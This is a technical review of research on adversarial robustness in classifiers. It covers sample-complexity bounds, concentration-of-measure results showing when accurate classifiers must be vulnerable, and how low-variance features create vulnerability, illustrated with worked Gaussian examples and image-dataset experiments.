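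A linear classifier cannot use this protection because it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so a change of ε in a feature always moves the score by ε|wᵢ|, whether or not the sign flips. With the ideal weights w = θ, the average score is 2τd and the attacker can lower it by εd. The classifier therefore withstands a budget of τ but fails on nearly every input at 3τ. In the example with 10,000 features, those budgets are 0.12 and 0.36. Once the budget exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has an error of at least one sixth under attack, however many samples it learns from. At budgets comparable to τ, learning a robust linear classifier takes at least on the order of √d/log d samples, close to the Gaussian requirement.

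Xiong and colleagues' summary that Gaussian mixtures can require more samples than Bernoulli mixtures is therefore accurate only if the classifier for the binary data can be non-linear. In the Gaussian model, using a non-linear classifier does not reduce the number of samples needed, because the lower bound on that number applies to every kind of classifier.

### Tests on digits, house numbers and photographs

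Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in real images. Their adversarially trained networks had robust test accuracies of 47% on CIFAR-10 and around 90% on MNIST, close to the results of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on the training images than on the test images for CIFAR-10, but only slightly higher for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network's clean test accuracy was about 87% (the paper calls this an error rate, evidently by mistake).

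The gap on CIFAR-10 suggests a shortage of training samples, but more samples might not close it. A large network can fit a finite training set robustly even if no classifier is robust on the whole distribution.

Schmidt and colleagues therefore trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. Each subset had balanced classes and contained all the smaller ones. For every subset size and test budget, they kept the best result across several network sizes and training budgets, so that poor settings would not be mistaken for a shortage of data. The attack was 20-step projected gradient descent.

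On all three datasets, models needed significantly more training images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. The evidence is clearest on SVHN, which is large enough for accuracy to level off as images are added. Clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

The Bernoulli model also predicts that rounding should help on MNIST. To test this, they replaced the network's first layer with a fixed one that turns each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, into two numbers:

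max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)).

For ε below 0.5, a black pixel gives zero in both of the layer's channels even after the attacker brightens it by ε. With this layer, networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At a test budget of 0.1, adding the layer without adversarial training nearly matched the best robustness of 2018. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the layer only removed the need to learn them. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are not close to binary.

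### A signal-to-noise ratio for attacked data

The theorem on Gaussian data covers only spherical classes, ℓ∞ attacks and a limited range of noise. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) extends the analysis to two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and any shared covariance Σ. It also covers attacks measured in many other norms, including ℓ2.

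Without an attacker, the difficulty of this problem depends on the signal-to-noise ratio 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), which is the distance between the class means in units of standard deviation. An attacker can shift the means towards each other by any z within the budget. Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as what remains after the worst shift:

AdvSNR = 2 · min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)).

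The optimal robust classifier's error under attack is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds AdvSNR/2.

One example compares two problems with the same ordinary ratio. Both have 10,000 independent features with variance 1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06. In the first problem, every feature has mean +0.06 in one class and −0.06 in the other. In the second, a single feature has means of ±6 and the rest carry no information. Both problems have an ordinary ratio of 12 and a clean error of about one in a billion. In the first, the attacker can move every mean to zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In the second, the attacker can only reduce the large mean from 6 to 5.94, so the error stays near one in a billion.

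The adversarial ratio, r, also determines how quickly a learner approaches the optimal robust classifier. Dan and colleagues proved that the best achievable excess error, meaning the error above the optimum, is proportional to

e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

apart from factors that matter less when r is large. The same formula with the ordinary ratio applies without an attacker. Suppose Σ = I, μ has an ℓ2 norm of 4 and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The ordinary ratio is 8 and the adversarial ratio is 6, so robust learning needs about e^3.5, or 33, times as many samples to reach the same excess error. But the best possible error also rises, from 0.003% to 0.13%, a factor of 43. The extra samples in this example accompany a problem that is harder even for a learner who knows the distribution.

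More samples do not help if the learning method converges to the wrong classifier. For spherical data, the averaging method approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier, which may not be the optimal robust one. Dan and colleagues simulated 50 features of variance 1 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. In one case, the mean was 1.1 in the first feature and 0.1 in the others. The attacker can erase the signal in the last 49 features, so the optimal robust classifier ignores them and has a 15.9% error under attack. Averaging still uses those features, so its error under attack stays near 19.9% even with unlimited data.

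Dan and colleagues also cite three 2019 papers which found that unlabelled inputs can supply the extra information. With enough unlabelled inputs, a learner can reach high robust accuracy using no more labelled samples than it needs for clean accuracy. Training on generated images is based on a similar idea.

### Classes that are far apart

Gaussian classes always overlap, so some error is unavoidable. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) asked whether robust learning still needs more samples than standard learning when a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They argue that this case matters because classes in many real tasks are well separated.

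The number of samples needed for robustness depends on how much of the gap between the classes remains under attack. If the attacker's budget is large enough to close the gap completely, only one linear boundary is perfectly robust. To find it, the training set must include inputs close to the edge of each class, and the number of samples this takes grows with the dimension d. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected error under attack is at least proportional to d/n, where n is the number of training samples. On the same distribution, a standard method that picks the boundary farthest from both classes has a clean error of order 1/n, so the ratio of the error under attack to the clean error grows at least in proportion to d.

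If a gap remains between the best boundary and the perturbed inputs, a simple form of adversarial training avoids this penalty. The algorithm takes each training input in turn, finds the worst perturbation against the current weights, and adds the perturbed input (times its label) to the weights if the classifier misclassifies it. Its expected error under attack is at most of order ρ²/n, where ρ is the ℓ2 diameter of the data, including all allowed perturbations, divided by the distance from the best boundary to the nearest perturbed input.

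For example, if the data have a diameter of 10 and lie at least 1 from the best boundary, ρ² is 100 without an attacker. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 raises it to (11/0.5)² = 484, so the guarantee requires about five times as many samples. At a budget of 0.9, ρ² is about 13,900 and the factor is about 139. Neither factor depends on the number of features.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the bound can still depend on the dimension d. Allowing every feature to change by ε makes the ℓ2 diameter at least 2ε√d, so the bound grows with d unless the spare distance also grows as √d. The theorems cover only linear classifiers, except that the upper bound extends to kernel methods, which apply a linear rule after transforming the inputs. They do not establish how many samples a neural network needs on photographs whose classes are separated.

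### Rates for boundaries of any shape

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, do not assume that the data follow a particular formula. They consider inputs in the unit cube and let η(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1. The Bayes-optimal boundary lies where η crosses 1/2. The attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε.

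Three properties of η set the learning rate. The average smoothness β̄ is the harmonic mean of the smoothness in each feature's direction, and β₋ is the smoothness in the roughest direction. A smoothness of 1 means that η changes at most in proportion to distance. The exponent α describes how rarely inputs are ambiguous: the share with η within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t^α. When αβ₋ < 1, the best guaranteed error under attack exceeds the Bayes-optimal classifier's clean error by an amount of order

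n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + ε^(β₋(1+α)/(β₋+1)).

For larger αβ₋, the second term is proportional to ε, with an extra logarithmic factor in one borderline case.

More samples shrink only the first term. The second remains even if the distribution is known exactly, because it comes from inputs near the boundary. Suppose η rises above 1/2 and falls back within a narrow stretch. A classifier that changes its label at both crossings is vulnerable on every input within ε of them, while one that keeps the same label throughout misclassifies some clean inputs. The optimal robust classifier uses whichever option gives the lower robust error, and rough functions can have many such stretches.

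With one feature, β̄ = β₋ = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are n^(−1/2) and 0.032. Ignoring constant factors, they are equal at 1,000 samples, and more data helps little after that. With ten features of the same smoothness, the attack term is unchanged, but the first term shrinks so much more slowly that the two are equal only at about 10¹² samples.

A learner also cannot always achieve the best rates for clean and robust accuracy at the same time. In the one-feature example with a budget of n^(−1/2), the best excess error under attack shrinks as n^(−3/8). If the learner must also achieve the best clean rate, its excess error under attack shrinks only as n^(−1/3). At a million samples, that error is about 1.8 times as large, again ignoring constants.

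Zhang and colleagues tested a method based on this theory on 569 breast-cancer cases with three features. Its error averaged 6.4% over 17 perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.08, compared with 6.8% for a neural network with standard adversarial training. This is a small difference on a small dataset, and it does not show that the rates predict behaviour on images.

The conflict need not arise on better-behaved distributions. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 algorithm by Lange and Vasilyan for a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. The algorithm produces a classifier with clean accuracy close to that of the best linear classifier, and only a small share of inputs, roughly proportional to the budget, lies near its boundary.

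## Distributions on which every accurate classifier is vulnerable

In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, a learner with enough training samples can find a robust classifier. On some other distributions, even a learner who knows the distribution exactly cannot find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The proofs of this result rely on concentration of measure.

### Why nearly every input is close to another class

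Take a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Choose any set A with probability p and enlarge it by adding every point within an ℓ2 distance t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the enlarged set has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A set with a flat boundary grows by exactly this amount, and every other shape grows at least as much.

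If A has probability 1/2, enlarging it by t = 2 raises its probability to at least 97.7% for every d. Two random points are typically about √(2d) apart, or 78 for d = 3072. A step of length 2, less than 3% of that distance, is enough to reach A from almost all random points.

Let A be the set of all inputs outside one class. If that class has substantial probability and nearly all points lie close to A, then nearly all of the class must lie close to A. An attacker can therefore move almost any input in the class into another class with a small change. An accurate classifier changes its answer when this happens, so it is vulnerable. A classifier that always gives the same answer avoids this problem but is not accurate.

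Ding and colleagues apply this argument to inputs distributed uniformly over the unit cube. Applying Φ to each feature of a standard Gaussian produces exactly this distribution. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so the map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. A step of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much probability as a step of 2.5ε in the Gaussian. For any set A with probability p of at least 1/2,

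P(within ε of A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε√(2π)).

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. For any one class, the other nine together contain a fraction p = 0.9 of all inputs, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Adding 0.5 × 2.51 gives 2.53, and Φ(2.53) is 0.994, so at least 99.4% of all inputs are in the other nine classes or within 0.5 of them. Subtracting the 90% in those nine classes leaves at least 9.4% of all inputs that are in the chosen class and within 0.5 of another. The chosen class contains 10% of all inputs, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer on at least 94% of it. This holds however the labels divide the cube.

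This result does not rule out robustness to small ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move a single feature halfway across its range. In the earlier example where the label depends only on the first feature, that is enough to attack every input, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is enough to attack only 6.3% of them.

### Is the cube more robust than the ball?

Ding and colleagues also consider inputs distributed uniformly over a ball of radius 1. For a set with probability p of at least 1/2, the share of inputs in the set or within ε of it is at least

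1 − (1 − ε²/4)^d / p.

With ten equal classes and d = 3072, an ℓ2 budget of 0.09 is enough to attack at least 97% of inputs. This budget is much smaller than 0.5, which suggests that the uniform distribution on the cube is more robust than the one on the ball.

However, the cube is also much larger. At d = 3072, two random points are typically √(d/6), or 22.6, apart in the cube but only about 1.4 apart in the ball. A budget of 0.5 in the cube is about 2% of the typical distance, while 0.09 in the ball is about 6%. Matching the budgets to the typical distance gives a different comparison:

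| Budget relative to typical distance | Cube: budget | Cube: share open to attack | Ball: budget | Ball: share open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.5 | at least 94% | 0.031 | no guarantee |
| 6.4% | 1.44 | at least 99.99% | 0.09 | at least 97% |

At equal relative budgets, the bounds show no advantage for the cube. They also do not prove that the ball is more robust, because its bound may be looser.

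The ball and the cube can be compared directly in a simpler case, where the ball is enlarged 16 times to match the cube's typical distance and a flat boundary through the centre separates two equal classes. For a small ℓ2 budget ε, the share of inputs within reach of the boundary is about 2.8ε in the ball. The share in the cube is about the same if the boundary is perpendicular to the long diagonal, but 2ε if it is perpendicular to one axis. The cube's advantage in this case is modest and depends on how the labels line up with the features.

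### Data from a smooth generator

Photographs do not fill a cube or a ball evenly. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more flexible model, in which a generator g turns a list z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image g(z). Many image-generating networks work this way. The number d, called the latent dimension, can be much smaller than the number of pixels.

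The generator must be smooth, meaning that similar values of z produce similar images:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂),

where ω is an increasing, invertible function. In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt, so L limits how fast the image can change. Let r(x) be the distance from image x to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier gives no single answer on more than half of the images, then

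P(r(x) ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

The proof resembles the one for the cube. The classifier's answers divide the space of z into regions, and nearly every z is a short step from a point that gets a different answer. Because the generator g is smooth, that step changes the image only slightly. The cube is a special case in which the generator applies Φ to each feature and L = 1/√(2π). The theorem counts changes in the classifier's answer, so it does not refer to true labels.

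When ω(t) = Lt, an attacker with a budget of 2L can change the classifier's answer on at least 83% of images. Whether 2L is a small change depends on the size of the images. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm matches that of z, about √d. With L = 1, the budget is therefore about 20% of an image's norm at d = 100 and 2% at d = 10,000. The result is weaker for a less smooth generator, because with L = 10 the budget is about 20% of the norm even at d = 10,000.

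Having more classes makes the attack easier. At a budget of L, the general form of the theorem guarantees success on 68% of images for two equal classes, 89% for ten and 96% for a hundred.

A classifier's vulnerability also depends on the shape of its decision regions. If g preserves distances up to a constant factor, a classifier whose boundary is flat in the space of z attains the two-class bound exactly. Classifiers with fragmented regions are far more vulnerable. Fawzi and colleagues consider one that assigns classes in a checkerboard pattern in the space of z, with cells one unit wide. At d = 100, a step of 0.05 in z changes its output at least 99% of the time, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

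The distance r(x) is measured only over changes that lead to another generated image. An attacker who can produce any image may need a smaller change, but if the classifier first replaces each input with the nearest generated image, the attacker needs a change of at least r(x)/2. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that when two classifiers agree on nearly all images, a single small perturbation usually changes both answers. This is one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

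Generators with d = 100 were trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 to test how close real networks come to the limit. The table gives perturbation sizes as a percentage of the average image norm. For a quarter of images, a perturbation no larger than the listed size is enough to change the network's answer.

| Dataset and network | Theoretical limit | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any image |
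|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, same type with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network ten times harder to attack when any change was allowed, but the theorem's limit on robustness was still 50 times higher. The theorem therefore does not explain most of these networks' fragility. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the limit is too high because they estimated the generator's smoothness conservatively. They also measured perturbations of z itself, for which smoothness does not matter. The limit there was 1.6% of the average norm of z, and the adversarially trained network reached 0.36%, so the theorem still allows a classifier more than four times as robust.

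### When the classifier already makes some errors

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) proves a theorem that does not require a particular distribution or distance measure. The argument starts from the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Let α(b) be the largest probability, over all sets with probability at least 1/2, that an input lies farther than b from the set. On a distribution with strong concentration of measure, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

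If the clean error is greater than α(b₁), an attacker with a budget of b₁ can raise the error above 1/2. If at least half of all inputs were farther than b₁ from every error, all but at most α(b₁) of the probability would lie within b₁ of those inputs, and none of it could be an error. The clean error would then be at most α(b₁), which contradicts the assumption, so more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Increasing the budget to b₁ + b₂ brings all but at most α(b₂) of the probability within reach of an error.

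This result covers Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres, cubes and balls. It also covers any distribution with independent features if the attacker's budget is the number of features changed. With 10,000 independent features and a clean error of 1%, changing 304 features is enough to raise the error to at least 99%. If the clean error is one in a million, 430 changes are enough. The result holds even for features with only two values, so rounding does not protect against an attacker who can flip features.

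The theorem defines errors relative to the true label, so a perfect classifier is perfectly robust because no change to an input can lead to an error. Under Fawzi and colleagues' definition, the same classifier can be vulnerable, because a small change to the input can alter its answer. Xiong and colleagues state that highly concentrated datasets are inevitably non-robust, but they omit the condition that the classifier already makes some errors.

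### Localised, separated classes can escape

These theorems do not apply to every high-dimensional distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian mixture, each class has strong concentration of measure, but a robust classifier exists because the classes are far apart. With 10,000 features and a standard deviation of 5, the class means are 200 apart, or 40 standard deviations.

A 2018 theorem by Ali Shafahi and colleagues includes a condition on how densely a class can be packed. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, restate it for two classes on a sphere in n dimensions. Let ε be the budget, measured along the surface. The share of the less common class that an attacker can change is at least

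1 − aβe^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

where a is the highest density of that class and β depends only on n. If the density is high enough anywhere, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

With n = 3072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about one in 4.7 million, so a density peak 4.7 million times higher cancels it. In high dimensions, a small contraction can raise the density that much. Shortening every side of a 3,072-dimensional cube by 0.5% raises the density inside by about the same factor. But an empty bound does not prove that a robust classifier exists, so Pal and colleagues look separately for necessary and sufficient conditions.

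Their necessary condition is that at least one class must place nearly all its probability in a very small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", but "localised" is less confusing, since a uniform distribution on a sphere has strong concentration of measure without being localised at all. The theorem assumes that the data lie inside a ball of radius 1, away from its edge. If a classifier has an error of at most δ under an ℓ2 budget of ε, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with volume at most

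C · e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. When all K classes are equally common, every class must meet a similar condition, with δ replaced by Kδ and C by the volume of the largest region.

The proof bounds how much of a region is safe from attack. An input is safe only if the classifier gives every point within ε of it the same label, so it must lie at least ε inside the region's boundary. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that this inner part has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. At n = 3072 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

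Many distributions meet this condition without allowing a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues point out that two classes could occupy the same tiny region, which would make even clean accuracy impossible. Robust classification can also be impossible when the classes do not overlap. Suppose two equal classes together fill a ball of radius 0.9 evenly. That ball has 0.9ⁿ of the unit ball's volume, which is small enough to meet the condition at ε = 0.1. Yet Ding and colleagues' ball theorem shows that, in high dimensions, every accurate classifier on this data is vulnerable at that budget.

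The sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. An input in Sₖ that is more than 2ε from the other sets keeps its label under attack, because it stays within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others. The condition does not limit the volume of the sets.

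One of Pal and colleagues' examples uses two classes that are each uniform over a thin slab inside the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. The first feature is always close to zero in one class, and the second feature is always close to zero in the other. The slabs cross but overlap very little. Under ℓ2 attacks of size up to 0.01, the error is at most about 2% in any number of dimensions. This fits Richardson and Weiss's claim that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability. Each slab is wide in n − 1 directions and has strong concentration of measure, but the classifier's boundary cuts through only a small part of it.

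In another example, the inputs lie on a sphere, and each class gathers around one of two opposite poles. An input's distance from its pole is equally likely to take any value from zero to the distance of the equator. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can then push only 6.4% of inputs across the equator, whatever the dimension. If the inputs covered the sphere evenly, the figure would be 68% in 100 dimensions and almost 100% in 3,072.

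The sufficient condition guarantees that a robust classifier exists but gives no general way to find one. Pal and colleagues construct one for data that lies close to low-dimensional flat surfaces, one for each class. Their classifier reconstructs an input from a small number of training images and takes a majority vote of their labels. The vote provably stays the same throughout a region around the input, and this region may extend much farther in some directions than in others.

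They compared this classifier with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The comparison used 100 MNIST test images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 1. At an attack budget of about 0.4, the smoothed network did worse than random guessing, while their classifier stayed about 97% accurate. But they only allowed attacks inside the region where their classifier's answer provably cannot change. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier's guarantee covers some large changes that defeat the smoothed network, but not that the classifier is more robust overall.

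Fawzi and colleagues argue that if people can recognise images despite small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very high latent dimension cannot be a good model of natural images. Pal and colleagues argue from the same premise that the classes in natural images are probably localised. Testing that conclusion directly would require measuring how localised and well separated the classes in real images are.

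## How low-variance features make a classifier vulnerable

The most accurate classifier can rely on a feature in which two classes differ only slightly, even when the classes are far apart overall. This happens when the feature varies so little within each class that the slight difference is enough to tell the classes apart. An attacker can then erase or reverse that difference with an equally small change.

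### How the optimal weights depend on variance

Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance Σ. Let Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the means and m the midpoint between them. The logarithm of each class's density is a constant minus ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels the terms that are quadratic in x, because both classes have the same Σ, and leaves

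log p₊(x) − log p₋(x) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m).

The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts + when this score is positive, so it is a linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ. An input's ℓ2 distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖. Each class mean differs from m by Δ/2, so its distance from the boundary is

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ / (2‖Σ⁻¹Δ‖).

If the features are independent, each feature's weight is the gap between its class means divided by its variance within a class. Halving a feature's standard deviation therefore quadruples its weight.

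For example, suppose the gap between the class means is 2 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.01. Each weight is the gap divided by the variance, so the weights are 2/0.25 = 8 and 0.1/0.0001 = 1000. The clean error is below one in ten million, but each class mean is only 0.058 from the boundary. Without feature 2, the distance increases to 1 and the clean error increases to 2.3%.

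An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 defeats the two-feature classifier on more than 99.99% of inputs, but raises the error of a classifier that uses only feature 1 to 3.6%. The two classes have the same covariance, so they are symmetric in the strict sense, but this symmetry alone does not make the Bayes-optimal classifier robust.

Correlated features can cause the same problem even when neither has a low variance. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1, a correlation of 0.99, and gaps of 2 and 1.8 between the class means. The difference between the features has a low variance. The optimal weights are about 11 and −9, so the classifier relies mainly on that difference, and each class mean is only 0.2 from the boundary. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.2 raises the classifier's error to about 50%. A classifier that adds the two features has a 21% error under the same attack.

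### Uninformative pixels and feature removal

Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, looked for features that help an attacker in MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8. They describe three harmful patterns:

- The feature barely varies in either class, like a pixel near the edge of the image.
- The class means are so close, relative to the spread, that the two distributions overlap heavily.
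- The feature varies little within one class, so a small change moves an input outside that class's normal range.

In each pattern, the spread or the gap is small compared with the change the attacker can make.

A pixel that is almost always black provides no information about the digit, so its optimal weight is zero. A trained linear classifier may still give it a substantial weight. The pixel then adds nearly the same amount to every score, and the classifier's constant term can cancel that amount, so the weight barely affects accuracy on clean images. But an attacker can change the pixel, and the large weight turns that change into a shift in the score.

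The formula for the optimal weights shows how this can happen by chance. With n training samples per class, a useless feature with standard deviation σ typically has an accidental gap of about σ√(2/n) between its class means. Dividing by the variance gives a weight of about √(2/n)/σ, which grows as σ shrinks. With 5,000 samples per class and σ = 0.001, the weight is about 20, compared with 8 for feature 1 in the example above. Adding 100 such features to feature 1 would barely affect clean accuracy, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 could lower the score by 20, when its average is only 8. This weakness comes from having too few samples, because the optimal weights for these features would be zero if they were computed from the true distribution.

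Izmailov and colleagues tested a neural network and two support vector machines, one linear and one non-linear. A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. After they rescaled every pixel to mean 0 and variance 1, the linear support vector machine had a clean error of about 3% and the other two classifiers about 1%.

The attack picks a pixel at random, changes it slightly and keeps the change if it moves the score towards the wrong class. Each pixel can change by only a set percentage of its value, up to 50%. The attack stops when the classification changes or the allowed change is used up. It needed a median of 903 steps against the linear classifier, 1,699 against the non-linear support vector machine and 1,911 against the neural network.

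Removing low-variance pixels cut the number of features from 784 to 298 but barely reduced errors under attack. Then removing pixels with low mutual information, a measure of how much a pixel's value reveals about the class, left 17 pixels and reduced the errors substantially. The linear classifier was slightly less accurate than the others on clean images but withstood large attacks better.

The classifier was still vulnerable when it used only the remaining 17 pixels. At the largest attack budget, its error rose from 3.4% to 93% on 3s and from 6.0% to 55% on 8s. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this difference to the lower variance of the 3s.

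Some of the improvement may come from giving the attacker fewer pixels to change, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, since removing the first 486 pixels made so little difference. That removal may have had little effect because the pixels were rescaled to have the same variance. If the attacker's budget applies to the rescaled values, pixels that originally varied little give the attacker no special advantage. The description does not make clear whether the budget applies before or after rescaling.

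Mutual information also does not fully test whether a feature is safe. In the two-feature example, selecting features by mutual information would favour feature 2, whose class means are ten standard deviations apart. A filter based on variance would flag feature 2 but miss the correlated pair, in which each feature varies widely. Izmailov and colleagues do not present feature removal as a complete defence. They also suggest expanding the training data so that the attack becomes small by comparison, but they did not test this.

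### When distances in the data differ from the attacker's

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) defines a useful feature as one that correlates with the label, and a non-robust feature as one that loses this correlation under attack. Feature 2 is both, because it averages +0.05 from the midpoint in the + class, and an attacker who lowers it by 0.1 changes that average to −0.05. Ilyas and colleagues used altered sets of photographs to show that networks learn such features. They also analysed Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance.

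In the Gaussian analysis, the classifier is vulnerable because the attacker's budget and the classifier's response depend on different measures of a change v. The budget limits the ℓ2 norm of v, while the response depends on the Mahalanobis length of v, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which measures the change in standard deviations. In the example, a change of 0.1 has the same ℓ2 norm in either feature, but it equals 0.2 standard deviations in feature 1 and 10 in feature 2.

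Their learner fits a mean and a covariance to the data. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the fitted Gaussian gives an input a low density. The attacker tries to raise this loss but pays a penalty for larger perturbations, with a strength set by C. For a learner that has found the true covariance, Ilyas and colleagues prove that the attack raises the loss, up to a constant factor, by

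tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a fixed total variance, this increase is smallest when Σ is spherical. With two independent features, a total variance of 2 and C = 4, it is 1.6 if both variances are 1, but 35.4 if they are 1.7 and 0.3.

The class means do not appear in this formula, which measures how poorly the fitted Gaussian describes attacked inputs, not how many of them the classifier gets wrong. A low-variance feature increases the loss even if it has the same mean in both classes, in which case its optimal weight is zero and changing it cannot alter the classifier's answer. Spherical covariance does directly help classification, however, because it makes the weights parallel to Δ. Each class mean is then ‖Δ‖/2 from the boundary, the greatest distance possible for a boundary through the midpoint.

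Robust training changes the learned covariance. For small budgets, the learner still finds the true means, but its covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where λ falls as the budget grows. This raises every variance, with the largest proportional increase in features that vary least. Setting 1/λ = 0.01 in the two-feature example corresponds to perturbations with a typical size of about 0.1. The learned variance of feature 1 rises only from 0.25 to 0.27, but that of feature 2 rises from 0.0001 to 0.011, about 110 times its true value. The weights become 7.4 and 9.0.

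Under an ℓ2 attack, the optimal robust classifier similarly weights features as if each had an extra variance of t. The formula from Dan and colleagues gives weights proportional to (Σ + tI)⁻¹Δ, where t is about 0.024 at a budget of 0.1.

| Classifier | Weights | Distance from class mean to boundary | Clean error | Error under ℓ2 attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 8 and 1000 | 0.058 | below 0.00001% | above 99.99% |
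| Feature 1 only | 8 and 0 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Robustly learned covariance | 7.4 and 9.0 | 0.67 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Optimal robust | 7.3 and 4.2 | 0.89 | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The classifier built from the robustly learned covariance nearly matches the optimal robust classifier. Its weights also turn towards the line between the class means, from an angle of 87 degrees to 48. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a preference for features that fit the attacker's norm. In this example, that preference lowers clean accuracy by almost two percentage points.

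### When low variance helps

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that robust accuracy requires a lower variance than clean accuracy does. They use Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, in which the class means have entries of typical size 1 and every feature has standard deviation σ. They asked how far σ must fall for the guaranteed error under attack to match the original guarantee for clean error. If σ falls to νσ, the guarantees match for ℓ∞ budgets up to

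(2√n − 1)(1 − ν) / (2√n + 4σ),

where n is the number of training samples and σ is the original standard deviation.

With unlimited samples, this limit approaches 1 − ν. A budget of 0.2 removes about 20% of the average score, so cutting the standard deviation by 20% restores the ratio of score to noise. With 25 samples and σ = 5, the limit is 0.3(1 − ν), so the same budget requires cutting the standard deviation by two thirds. The theorem compares upper bounds on the errors, so the actual errors may differ.

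The two conclusions are compatible because Lee and colleagues keep the class means fixed and far apart relative to the budget, while Izmailov and colleagues' harmful features have small gaps between class means. The following changes to the two-feature example show why the gap matters. Each row describes the Bayes-optimal classifier for the changed data.

| Change | Distance from class mean to boundary | Clean error | Error under ℓ2 attack of 0.1 |
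|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | below 0.00001% | above 99.99% |
| Cut feature 1's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.005 | 1.0 | below 0.00001% | below 0.00001% |
| Raise feature 2's standard deviation from 0.01 to 1 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Multiply feature 2 by 100 (gap 10, standard deviation 1) | 4.5 | below 0.00001% | below 0.00001% |

Cutting the variance of feature 1 improves robustness because the gap between the classes on that feature is 20 times the attacker's budget. Raising the variance of feature 2 also improves robustness, but only because the feature becomes too noisy for the classifier to rely on. Multiplying feature 2 by 100 keeps its gap at ten standard deviations but makes the gap large compared with the attacker's budget.

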